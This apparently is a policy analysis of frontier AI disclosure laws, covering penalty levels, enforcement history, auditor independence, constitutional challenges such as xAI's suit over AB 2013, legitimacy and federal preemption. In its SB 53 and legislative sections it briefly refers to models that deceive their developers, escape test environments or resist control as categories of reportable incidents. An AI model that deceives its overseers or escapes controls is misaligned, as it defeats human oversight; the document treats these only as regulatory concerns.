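SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish required documents, making materially false statements or failing to report incidents (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York has the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, plus a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for certain filing failures (National Law Review). The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

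OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue for 2025 at over $20 billion, Sherwood News reported. At $20 billion a year, California's maximum penalty for one violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. The EU figure is somewhat high because the EU bases its maximum on actual turnover in the previous financial year, which was lower for a company growing so fast.

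The gap between the laws depends on how a court counts violations. Suppose a developer files a required incident report 30 days late, or fails to file 80 required reports.

| What the court counts | SB 53 | RAISE Act | California's Unfair Competition Law | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One late report, once | $1 million | $1 million | $2,500 | Up to $600 million |
| One late report, for each of 30 days | $30 million | $88 million | $75,000 | Up to $600 million |
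| 80 missing reports, once each | $80 million | $238 million | $200,000 | Up to $600 million |

These are maximum penalties for a single defendant, and the New York column leaves out the $1,000 daily penalty. Its figures also count every violation after the first as "subsequent". A developer would argue that 80 reports missing for the same reason are one violation, or that none of the others was "subsequent" until a court had ruled on the first.

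Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can collect the most in penalties when violations are counted by person or by message. If a court counted every misleading communication as a violation, as California courts did with Johnson & Johnson's marketing, 240,000 communications would bring $600 million in penalties, equal to the EU's maximum. A false safety claim on a widely used product could produce that many violations in a day, but a report that never reached the Office of Emergency Services would not, because it misled nobody outside the company.

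A penalty ceiling based on turnover avoids most of this argument and stays meaningful as a company grows, but it can't make up for a regulator that fails to notice violations. If a developer expects the state to discover one in ten concealed incidents, a $1 million penalty costs it an average of $100,000 per concealed incident. The developer might still report incidents for fear of whistleblowers, lawsuits or reputational damage, which may matter more than any fine under SB 53 to a company selling shares.

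### Missing results from clinical trials

The United States already has a disclosure law with large penalties that nobody imposes. Drug companies had a history of publishing trials that made their products look good and withholding others. In 2007 Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. For most trials of drugs and medical devices, the act required whoever was responsible to post summary results on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of finishing the main data collection. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seek penalties of up to $10,000 a day from those who ignored a warning, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could withhold grants.

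Early compliance was poor. *Compliance with Results Reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson et al., 2015) identified 13,327 trials that ended between January 2008 and August 2012 and that the law very probably covered. Only 13.4% had reported results within a year, and 38.3% had done so by September 2013. Some of the remaining trials may have had legal grounds for delay, but too few to explain such low figures.

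Part of the trouble was uncertainty about what the statute required. The health department issued a detailed rule in September 2016, nine years after the law passed, and it took effect in January 2017. The rule helped but didn't fix the problem. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that of 4,209 trials due to report under the rule, 40.9% had reported on time and 63.8% had reported at all. Companies did better than universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government.

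In the rule, the department also exempted trials finished before January 2017 if regulators had not yet approved the product when the trial ended, even if they approved it later. Charles Seife, a journalism professor, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, sued. In February 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled that the statute required researchers to report those results. The ruling restored a duty covering about ten years of trials, but it did not oblige the FDA to fine anyone who failed to report.

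The FDA sent its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021, more than 13 years after Congress passed the law. By the end of 2024 it had published fewer than ten such notices and imposed no fines. NIH was lenient too. In 2022 the health department's inspector general examined 72 NIH-funded trials and found that the results of 37 were posted late or not at all. NIH had kept funding new research by some of the people responsible.

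The FDA could enforce the reporting requirement at little cost, since most of those who received a warning letter then filed the missing results. A state official who wrote to every developer that missed a quarterly risk summary might get similar compliance without a lawsuit.

In some ways frontier AI should be easier to police than clinical trials. ClinicalTrials.gov lists hundreds of thousands of studies, while the new laws cover perhaps 15 companies, which are more like large drug manufacturers than busy university researchers. But sponsors had to register trials publicly before the results came in, so outsiders could measure failures to report by looking for registered trials without results. AI developers don't have to list their internal models or tests publicly, so researchers have no similar list to check for incidents that a company never reported.

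### Paying private experts to check

Illinois will rely on private auditors once its mandatory audits begin in 2028. California chose to regulate the auditors first. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

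AB 1405 covers anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law. These auditors must register with the state's Government Operations Agency from 2029, and the registry should open in 2027. They may not take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not review their own earlier work. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the audited company must wait 12 months before auditing it. Reports must state the audit's limits, any shortcomings and the steps taken to fix them, and auditors must keep their records for ten years.

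Under SB 813, auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks can apply for a higher status as independent verification organisations. These organisations will have to report their methods and relevant funding sources to the agency and the Legislature every year. If a developer that uses one is sued over harm from a model, the court may treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive. Mondaq interprets this as a possible mitigating factor.

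The incentive could attract careful developers, but also developers looking for easy protection. The company still picks and pays the auditor, and an auditor who writes a harsh report may not be hired again. Guha and colleagues say the independence of outside auditors and the accuracy of their work are notoriously hard to trust.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers worked with the state regulator to change this system for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors to those plants at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit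 when it was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

That result supports ARI's plan to route verifiers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, and it suggests that California's conflict rules don't go far enough. AB 1405 bars an auditor from having certain interests in a client, but it doesn't remove the incentive that distorted the Gujarat audits, the hope of being rehired.

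A government can recheck a pollution measurement much more easily than an estimate of the risk that a model will deceive its developer. To repeat a verifier's work on a frontier model, it needs people who can run the tests and the right to access the model, its logs and the staff who trained it. Verifiers could let a small public team cover more companies, but a government that can't check any of their findings would be trusting firms paid by the developers instead of the developers themselves.

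## Overreach and the legal limits on each institution

To check a developer's claims, officials have to demand test logs, internal records and access to staff, and the developer may ask a court to rule that they have demanded too much. In the United States, the developer can argue that the institution had no authority to impose the duty. This is mainly a problem for regulators and presidents, and a legislature can fix it by passing a new law. The developer can also argue that the Constitution protects it from having to make the disclosure, whoever demands it, and no ordinary law can override that protection.

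### What an agency may do under its statute

In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted the Clean Power Plan, which used a rarely used section of the Clean Air Act to push power companies to switch from coal to gas, wind and solar. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress had not given the agency the power to do this. The Court relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency claiming a power of great economic or political importance needs more than a plausible reading of an old law. The agency must point to "clear congressional authorization", according to the ruling as quoted in *West Virginia v. EPA, 20-1530*, a case summary published by the National Association of Attorneys General.

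Two years later the Court also made it harder for agencies to win disputes over smaller questions. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which fishing businesses challenged a rule that made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, courts must now decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority, and may not defer to the agency just because the law is unclear.

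Congress can still leave choices to an agency by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that a court then checks that the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and gave a reasoned explanation.

Disclosure rules made under old, general laws are the most vulnerable to legal challenge, though some are more vulnerable than others. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal had fairly good support because the Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to collect information. A quarterly questionnaire for a few companies is also a much smaller step than changing how a country generates electricity. A developer could still have argued that Congress wrote the act for other purposes. The Federal Communications Commission would have a harder time defending an AI disclosure standard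 under its telecommunications statute.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the major questions doctrine will require Congress to pass a new law before agencies can regulate AI development. But its main examples are government approval before a model's release and the classification of AI research as secret. Both would restrict developers far more than a duty to report, so the paper's conclusion doesn't rule out a modest reporting rule under existing law.

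A new statute such as the FRONTIER Act would remove most of this risk. It would expressly tell the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a developer could hardly call that power unexpected. *Loper Bright* would still matter wherever the drafting was unclear. Section 4 of the bill, for instance, doesn't mention the minimum requirements. Before 2024, a court might have deferred to the department's view that developers must meet them anyway, but now a judge would decide the point independently.

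Both Supreme Court rulings concern federal agencies. New York's courts apply their own limits to state agencies, which could matter for DIGIT, the state's new AI office. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had tried and failed to agree on restrictions themselves. A developer could cite *Boreali* if DIGIT required reports of incidents outside the statute's narrow definition. DIGIT would have the better argument because it has express permission to consider additional reporting requirements and the health agency had nothing similar, but amending the statute would be safer.

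### The climate rule that never took effect

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has one of the broadest disclosure powers of any US agency, but its climate rule shows that much can still go wrong with a disclosure mandate. In March 2024 the SEC adopted rules requiring listed companies to report material climate-related risks and how they managed them. The rules also required larger companies to report their material greenhouse gas emissions.

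Opponents of the SEC's climate disclosure rules sued at once. According to Ballotpedia's *SEC formally proposes rescinding Biden-era climate disclosure rule*, nine lawsuits reached the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, and the SEC put the rules on hold on 4 April 2024, within a month of adopting them. After Trump took office, the SEC voted on 27 March 2025 to stop defending the rules, Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* reports. In September 2025 the court suspended the case and told the agency to reconsider the rules or resume defending them.

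On 29 May 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind its climate-related disclosure rules, calling them "a dramatic overreach of the Commission's statutory authority". Commissioner Mark Uyeda, who had voted against the rules in 2024, said financial regulators should learn from them that "their expertise is narrow and their authority is not without limit", as quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. The SEC received more than 19,000 comments before the 3 August deadline, most of them form letters, according to Mondaq's *Rescinded, Required, Pending* (2026). It told the court on 31 August that it was still reviewing them. The rules remained on hold and had never taken effect.

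No court decided whether the SEC had exceeded its authority. The agency admitted that it had, but this is weak evidence because the admission came from commissioners who disagreed with the policy. Opponents didn't need to win in court, because they delayed the rules until an election replaced the people defending them.

An SEC rule on frontier AI safety would face the same objections, perhaps stronger ones, because it would mainly protect the public from catastrophes rather than investors from losses. A regulator acting under an AI safety statute could answer them much more easily, though it could still face years of litigation.

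### Three tests for compelled speech

The First Amendment protects companies' right not to speak as well as their right to speak. US courts use three main tests to decide whether the government may make a company disclose something.

| Test | What it usually covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient, from *Zauderer* (1985) | Plain, uncontroversial facts about a company's goods or services | The duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome |
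| Intermediate, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial aim and goes no further than it needs to |
| Strict scrutiny | Opinions, contested statements and other non-commercial speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling aim |

The lawyer in *Zauderer* had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. Ohio disciplined him for not saying that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the duty to add that fact because the state was only making an advertisement more accurate. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California had required certain clinics opposed to abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply this lenient test because the notice, though factual, concerned a highly controversial subject.

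Two 2024 rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are especially relevant to AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Elon Musk's social media company challenged a California law that made large platforms report how they defined and policed hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. The state argued that companies only had to describe their existing policies. The court disagreed, reasoning that a company takes a position on a political controversy when it decides what counts as hate speech. It applied strict scrutiny and held that these requirements were probably unconstitutional. In 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce them.

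*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law to protect children online. Before offering a new feature that children were likely to use, a business had to assess in writing how it might harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. Businesses had to give these assessments to the Attorney General on request, and the law kept them confidential. The Ninth Circuit still held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give opinions about harmful speech.

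### Facts and predictions in the climate cases

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit gave its most useful guidance yet for AI disclosure in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), SB 253 makes companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 would make companies with more than $500 million publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change.

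The court allowed California to keep requiring companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. It treated these disclosures as commercial speech and applied the intermediate test. But it held that the state probably could not make companies report the emissions of their suppliers and customers. Those figures concerned other people's conduct, and companies would often have to estimate them from industry averages.

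SB 261's requirement to report risks also failed. The judges distinguished a record of past emissions from a prediction about future laws, lawsuits and reputational damage. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, they objected that companies would have to express "subjective, value-laden judgments" on a contested subject within a framework set by the state.

The Ninth Circuit's ruling is preliminary, and the court was divided. One of the three judges, Mark Bennett, would have blocked SB 253 completely. He argued that information doesn't become commercial speech merely because investors might find it useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. The article says his dissent could lead a larger panel or the Supreme Court to review the case. If Bennett's view prevailed, even factual disclosure would become harder to require.

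### xAI's challenge and the trade-secret claim

Frontier developers have so far tested these arguments mainly against a different California law, AB 2013. It requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. The law covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before the governor signed it.

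xAI, Musk's AI company, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also claimed that the law compelled speech and was too vague.

The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property. Whether forced disclosure amounts to a taking depends largely on whether the company could reasonably expect confidentiality under the law in force when it developed the information. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, a LawAI commentary, that AB2013's coverage of older models could therefore help xAI.

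Legal challenges to disclosure laws can succeed. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand, because competitors could have used the lists to work out recipes.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms without showing what was special about its own data, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI's trade secret claim was also harder to believe because OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries. xAI posted a limited one itself the day after it sued.

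The judge took the speech claim more seriously. He read the law as requiring companies to speak directly to the public, which normally brings strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. He found the speech probably commercial, because customers could use the information to compare models, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. PPC Land reports that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not that it was likely to win. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* rightly cautions that he did not declare the law constitutional.

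xAI appealed. At the Ninth Circuit hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of its case and mentioned recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

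SB 53 is less open to the trade-secret objection because it allows redactions and its duty to publish model reports doesn't apply to models released before the law took effect. The drawback is that the company decides what to redact. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials holding the unredacted copy could question a redaction without exposing the secret to competitors.

### SB 53's duties, one at a time

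In all these cases, companies challenged statutes. A detailed statute avoids the SEC's problem, but the First Amendment applies equally to legislatures, regulators and presidents. It also limits court orders to publish, though an order that corrects a proven deception is easier to defend than a general duty on companies that have done nothing wrong.

SB 53's four main kinds of disclosure differ a good deal in how exposed they are.

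A duty to disclose basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, is the safest legally. Customers need these facts to choose a product, and none of them is controversial. They are also simpler than the emissions data that the Ninth Circuit allowed California to require.

Confidential incident reports are nearly as safe, because they mostly record past events. In the xAI case, Judge Bernal distinguished reports to government from disclosures to the public and reserved the presumption of strict scrutiny for public disclosures. The state also has a strong argument that it can't respond to an emergency it doesn't know about.

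The category for models that deceive their developers is the most vulnerable to legal challenge. Because a report is due only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", a company could object that filing one means admitting to a danger it disputes. A duty to report every escape from a test environment, whether or not anyone was injured, would require more reports, but companies would have to offer less opinion in them. California needed this broader definition after the Hugging Face attack, and it may also be easier to defend in court.

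Requiring developers to disclose their own safety frameworks carries a moderate legal risk. Letting them say whether, as well as how, they deal with each topic gives the state only a limited defense. The law in *X Corp.* also let platforms say whether they had a definition of hate speech, and the court still found that it forced them into a political debate. California can answer that securing model weights or screening requests for bioweapon recipes is a matter of product safety, not politics. That answer is fairly strong for weapons and theft but weaker for models that resist control, because some developers consider that idea speculative and could object to writing about it under headings the state has chosen.

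The requirement to follow the framework is less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the requirement to publish it, because a rule about following the framework regulates conduct rather than speech. The ban on materially false statements is also less vulnerable, because the First Amendment gives little protection to a company that misleads its customers.

The duty to publish risk assessments is the most exposed to legal challenge. Part of a large developer's risk summary is factual, such as which tests the company ran and how the model scored. The rest is a prediction about what other people might do with the model or how it might behave in untested conditions. These predictions resemble the climate-risk reports that failed in November and the harm assessments in *NetChoice*.

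SB 53 differs from both SB 261 and the law in *NetChoice*. SB 261 required a company to predict how the world would affect its business, while SB 53 requires it to assess a product that it built and tested. The law in *NetChoice* targeted harmful content, which made it look like an indirect way to censor speech. California could also argue that the assessments help buyers and investors. Anthropic's share-listing documents include 93 pages of risks, which suggests that investors care about them. But legislators passed SB 53 mainly to protect the public. Judge Bernal relied on AB 2013's purpose of helping consumers choose, so he might not have treated a warning meant for bystanders as commercial speech.

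If strict scrutiny applied, few judges would deny that preventing mass deaths is a compelling aim, but California would find it harder to show that it could not achieve that aim with less compelled speech. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit suggested encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly. California can answer the first suggestion by pointing to developers' patchy record of voluntary disclosure. The second is awkward because it implies that the state would be on safer legal ground forbidding a dangerous release than requiring a company to publish its opinion of the danger. A plain duty to install a safeguard, like the shutdown ability in SB 1047, might raise fewer speech problems than SB 53.

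The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk have the same predictive content, but only state officials read them. Their confidentiality should help under Judge Bernal's distinction, though *NetChoice* shows that it isn't enough by itself.

The working group's hope that publication would put pressure on companies could also count against California. In the climate litigation, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph* accused legislators of using compelled speech to shame and pressure corporations. A developer could accuse California of the same thing, so the state would do better to stress how officials, customers and researchers can use the information.

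The Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind the federal judges who would hear a challenge to New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois statute. New York copied California's framework and model-report duties, so two appeals courts could rule differently on the same wording.

### Narrow duties that still tell readers something

If legislators removed every duty that a court might question, they could end up requiring very little, as AB 2013 suggests. Sokhansanj describes the summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic posted as high-level and general, OpenAI's especially. If the Attorney General accepts them, xAI will struggle to prove that the law exposes anyone's secrets, but readers will learn little about the training data. A version of SB 53 that required only release dates and supported languages would do almost nothing for safety, even though companies would have almost no grounds to challenge it.

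The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues against that kind of retreat. The institute, which defends free speech, supported California in the xAI appeal. It wants courts to give governments substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products, so that companies don't decide by themselves what the public may know. The argument is sound because people can't have an informed debate about AI if its developers control most of the evidence. But it doesn't settle what to do about forecasts of catastrophic risk, since nobody can yet say whether they are accurate.

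Legislators can keep most of the value of disclosure by asking for more facts and fewer conclusions. At a January 2026 hearing in the climate case, the judges tried to distinguish standardised data from narrative that depends on a company's judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. A factual AI report could list each dangerous-capability test, the number of attempts, the model's score, whether safeguards were switched on, how long outside testers had access and how often the model escaped its controls. A specialist could learn more from that than from a paragraph calling the risk low, and the company couldn't easily object that it was being made to state an opinion.

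A regulator could choose the tests and replace them as models outgrew them. But a developer may know from its own research why a good score is misleading, and a form that asks only for facts such as scores wouldn't reveal it. The state could still ask for that explanation confidentially, in a separate section of the law so that the rest would survive if a court struck the request down. Even a severability clause doesn't guarantee that, however. SB 253 has one, but the Ninth Circuit still sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the valid emissions duties could stand without the invalid ones.

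### Limits on the European Commission

European companies and US developers operating in Europe can also challenge the Commission, but on different grounds. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, meaning that they must suit their purpose and go no further than necessary. A developer that thinks the Commission has demanded too many documents can ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's long and detailed demand for information from the cement maker HeidelbergCement, because the Commission had explained too vaguely what it was investigating. Under the AI Act, the Court can also cancel, reduce or increase a fine, and officials must protect the trade secrets they receive.

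The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects free expression and the freedom to run a business, but judges weigh both against public aims and give legislators considerable discretion. In November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large online platform, which requires it to assess risks and publish an archive of advertisements. A requirement to publish risk forecasts is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge in Europe than in California. A developer in Europe has a better chance of narrowing a particular request than of escaping the duty to assess risks.

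## Democratic legitimacy, industry influence and the division between states and Congress

Judges can decide whether a disclosure duty is lawful, but a lawful duty may still lack democratic legitimacy. Its legitimacy depends on who consented to it, who can remove the people who administer it, and whether the public can see what developers disclose. No institution does well on all three criteria.

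| Institution | Who consented to the duty | Who can remove the people in charge | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Elected members, in a recorded vote | Voters | The bill and the votes; developers' reports only if the statute requires publication |
| Regulator | Legislators for the broad duty, appointed officials for the details | Usually a governor or president | Draft rules, comments and reasons; filed reports are often confidential |
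| Executive using existing powers | Legislators who passed an older law, often for another purpose | Voters, for a president or governor; those leaders, for most agency heads | Usually little |
| Court | Legislators who passed an older law, or earlier judges for claims such as negligence | Almost nobody for federal judges; voters for many state judges | Hearings and filings, unless a judge seals them |

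Legislators have the clearest claim to voters' consent because they vote on the disclosure requirement itself. A regulator's claim is less direct, and under the FRONTIER Act it would be weaker than usual. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules. The president would choose the Secretary, and the Senate would vote on that appointment but not on the Under Secretary's.

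State attorneys general are executive officials, but voters elect them in 43 states, including California, New York and Illinois. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats gained the office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November 2026. Iowa's Republican attorney general, Brenna Bird, had led the 15 states that told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack. Her Democratic successor will decide whether Iowa pursues the matter. Elections make these prosecutors answerable to the public, but also give them a reason to sue companies that voters dislike.

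Appointed regulators can make up for some of their distance from voters through public comment. A US federal agency has to answer significant objections to a draft rule, while a legislature doesn't have to answer objections to a bill. But officials can't rely on the number of comments to measure public support. In 2021 New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments in a 2017 federal proceeding on internet regulation were fake, including about 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. One comment explaining why a proposed safety test measures the wrong thing would help a regulator more than many copies of a form letter.

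### Surviving two changes of administration

Supporters of a disclosure law also have to consider who will interpret it after the next election. In *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power*, Stephenson (2006) examined how a legislator should choose between an agency and a court to interpret a law. He argued that an agency tends to apply the same political leaning across a whole law but to change that leaning over time. Courts lean different ways on different questions, but seldom reopen a question they have settled.

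A president can appoint and dismiss agency heads and direct their work, and agencies may abandon their earlier interpretations. Judges are harder to control centrally and usually follow precedent. Stephenson cites a count suggesting that the Supreme Court overturned about 50 of its own interpretations of statutes between 1961 and 1987, fewer than two a year. He calls the contrast a simplification because courts sometimes reverse themselves.

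Suppose a disclosure law leaves three questions open and has to last through three four-year administrations. The first and third favour disclosure, and the second opposes it. An agency and a court might interpret the law like this:

| Open question | Agency, years 1–4 | Agency, years 5–8 | Agency, years 9–12 | Court, years 1–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report an escape that hurt nobody? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
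| Must it justify each redaction in detail? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must it file a new report after retraining a model? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The agency and the court each produce the stronger duty two-thirds of the time, but they fall short in different ways. The agency collects very little for four years, and a near miss from those years may leave no record for a later administration to examine. The court never requires reports on retrained models, however dangerous retraining turns out to be. Stephenson describes this as a choice between spreading political risk over time, by relying on an agency, and spreading it across questions, by relying on courts.

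A steady flow of records matters a great deal for incident reports, which favours the court in this example. But the court loses this advantage if its one narrow answer concerns escapes. Stephenson also notes that courts mostly can't write detailed regulations, so a legislature that wants a quarterly reporting form needs an agency to design it.

Vermeule (2006), in *The Delegation Lottery*, replied that statutes often don't make clear whether an agency or a court has the last word, so legislators can't be sure of that either. That objection has lost some of its force in federal law since *Loper Bright* (2024), under which judges decide what an unclear statute means. If Congress wants a regulator to be able to change what counts as an incident, it should therefore say so expressly. Vermeule also doubted that legislators care much about consistency, compared with expertise and getting the policies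 they want. He may well be right, but a disclosure duty that lapses every few years is still a poor way to gather evidence.

Legislators can avoid part of the risk of delegation by settling the essential questions themselves. *Legislating for Litigation*, a law review article, argues that legislators have more reason to write detailed statutes when they rely on lawsuits for enforcement, because courts are harder to supervise after a law passes.

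A hostile president could leave even a detailed federal duty unenforced. The FRONTIER Act would reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general opt in and sue developers for penalties. But the bill's verification section would block or pause a state's suit while a federal suit over the same violations is pending (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). An administration that wanted to protect a developer could bring a weak case and settle it cheaply, which might also end the states' claims.

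### How developers changed their positions

Developers have changed their positions on regulation almost as quickly as administrations have. In August 2025, OpenAI urged Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which could have spared them separate duties under SB 53. OpenAI proposed its own federal framework in June 2026, and in August, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic backed SB 53 in 2025 and later drafted a federal bill.

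These companies may sincerely want stricter rules and also expect to benefit from them. They can afford to comply, they already publish much of the material, and a company that writes the first draft can leave out what it dislikes. Anthropic's draft, for example, would let only a federal judge halt a model. A developer's position on the provisions that would restrict it most, such as a requirement to use an auditor it can't choose, is therefore more informative than its public support for regulation in general.

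People who disagree about much else now support disclosure. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates both support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Their agreement makes a law easier to pass, but the two groups may have different laws in mind. Both could support incident reporting in 2025, but the final version of SB 53 left out most model thefts and escapes that hurt nobody.

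### Whether legislators or regulators are easier to influence

There is good evidence that companies can influence legislators. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found more than 10,000 state bills over eight years that were largely copied from model text supplied by companies and interest groups. More than 2,100 became law. OpenAI has also lobbied with some success. TIME reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) that the company had asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk, and that the text lawmakers later approved did not classify them that way. Other companies had lobbied for the same result, so it can't be attributed to OpenAI alone.

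Companies and their executives can also spend money on elections. In 2025 the political group Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million pledged by backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. Appointed officials at DIGIT, New York's AI office, do not run for election, so campaign spending cannot target them directly, though companies can still lobby the governor who oversees the office.

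Regulators may also be open to industry influence through public comments. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined about 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them. Agencies appeared to change their final rules to suit business commenters, but not other interest groups. Businesses may have sent better evidence, so this doesn't prove that the agencies acted improperly, but it suggests that a right to comment is more useful to people who can pay specialists to use it.

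A regulator that depends on a company's expertise can also lose control of its own checks. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do part of its certification work on the 737 MAX, the airliner whose two crashes killed 346 people. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role reported possible undue pressure. Frontier AI regulators may face a similar problem if they rely on developers' staff.

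None of this evidence compares legislators and regulators on the same decision, so it can't settle which are easier to influence. Timing probably matters more than which body decides. Campaigners and journalists pay attention when a major bill passes, but unlike developers, few of them will still be following when a regulator revises a reporting form for the third time. But legislators can make large concessions in a few days at the end of a session, as California's did in September 2025. A regulator normally has to publish its draft and explain the final text, so outsiders can at least see what changed. Legislators could make companies' influence even easier to trace by requiring the regulator to publish a record of its meetings with developers and any draft wording they supply.

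### What Congress would take from the states

Trahan and Obernolte proposed two versions of preemption together in June and July 2026, and Trahan outlined a third on her own in November.

| Version | State laws it would displace | What states would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of 4 June | Laws specifically regulating how developers build AI models, for three years | General laws, and rules on releasing and using AI |
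| FRONTIER Act, introduced 23 July | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports | General laws, protections for minors, and rules on how states and businesses use AI |
| Trahan's outline, 19 November | Frontier AI laws weaker than the federal one | Frontier AI laws more protective than the federal one |

Section 121 of the June draft would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded this could displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office told Saxena that the section would also cover AB 2013, California's training-data law.

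The federal transparency and audit duties would have expired with the freeze after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States would then have regained their powers, but developers could have had no such duties until the next state law took effect.

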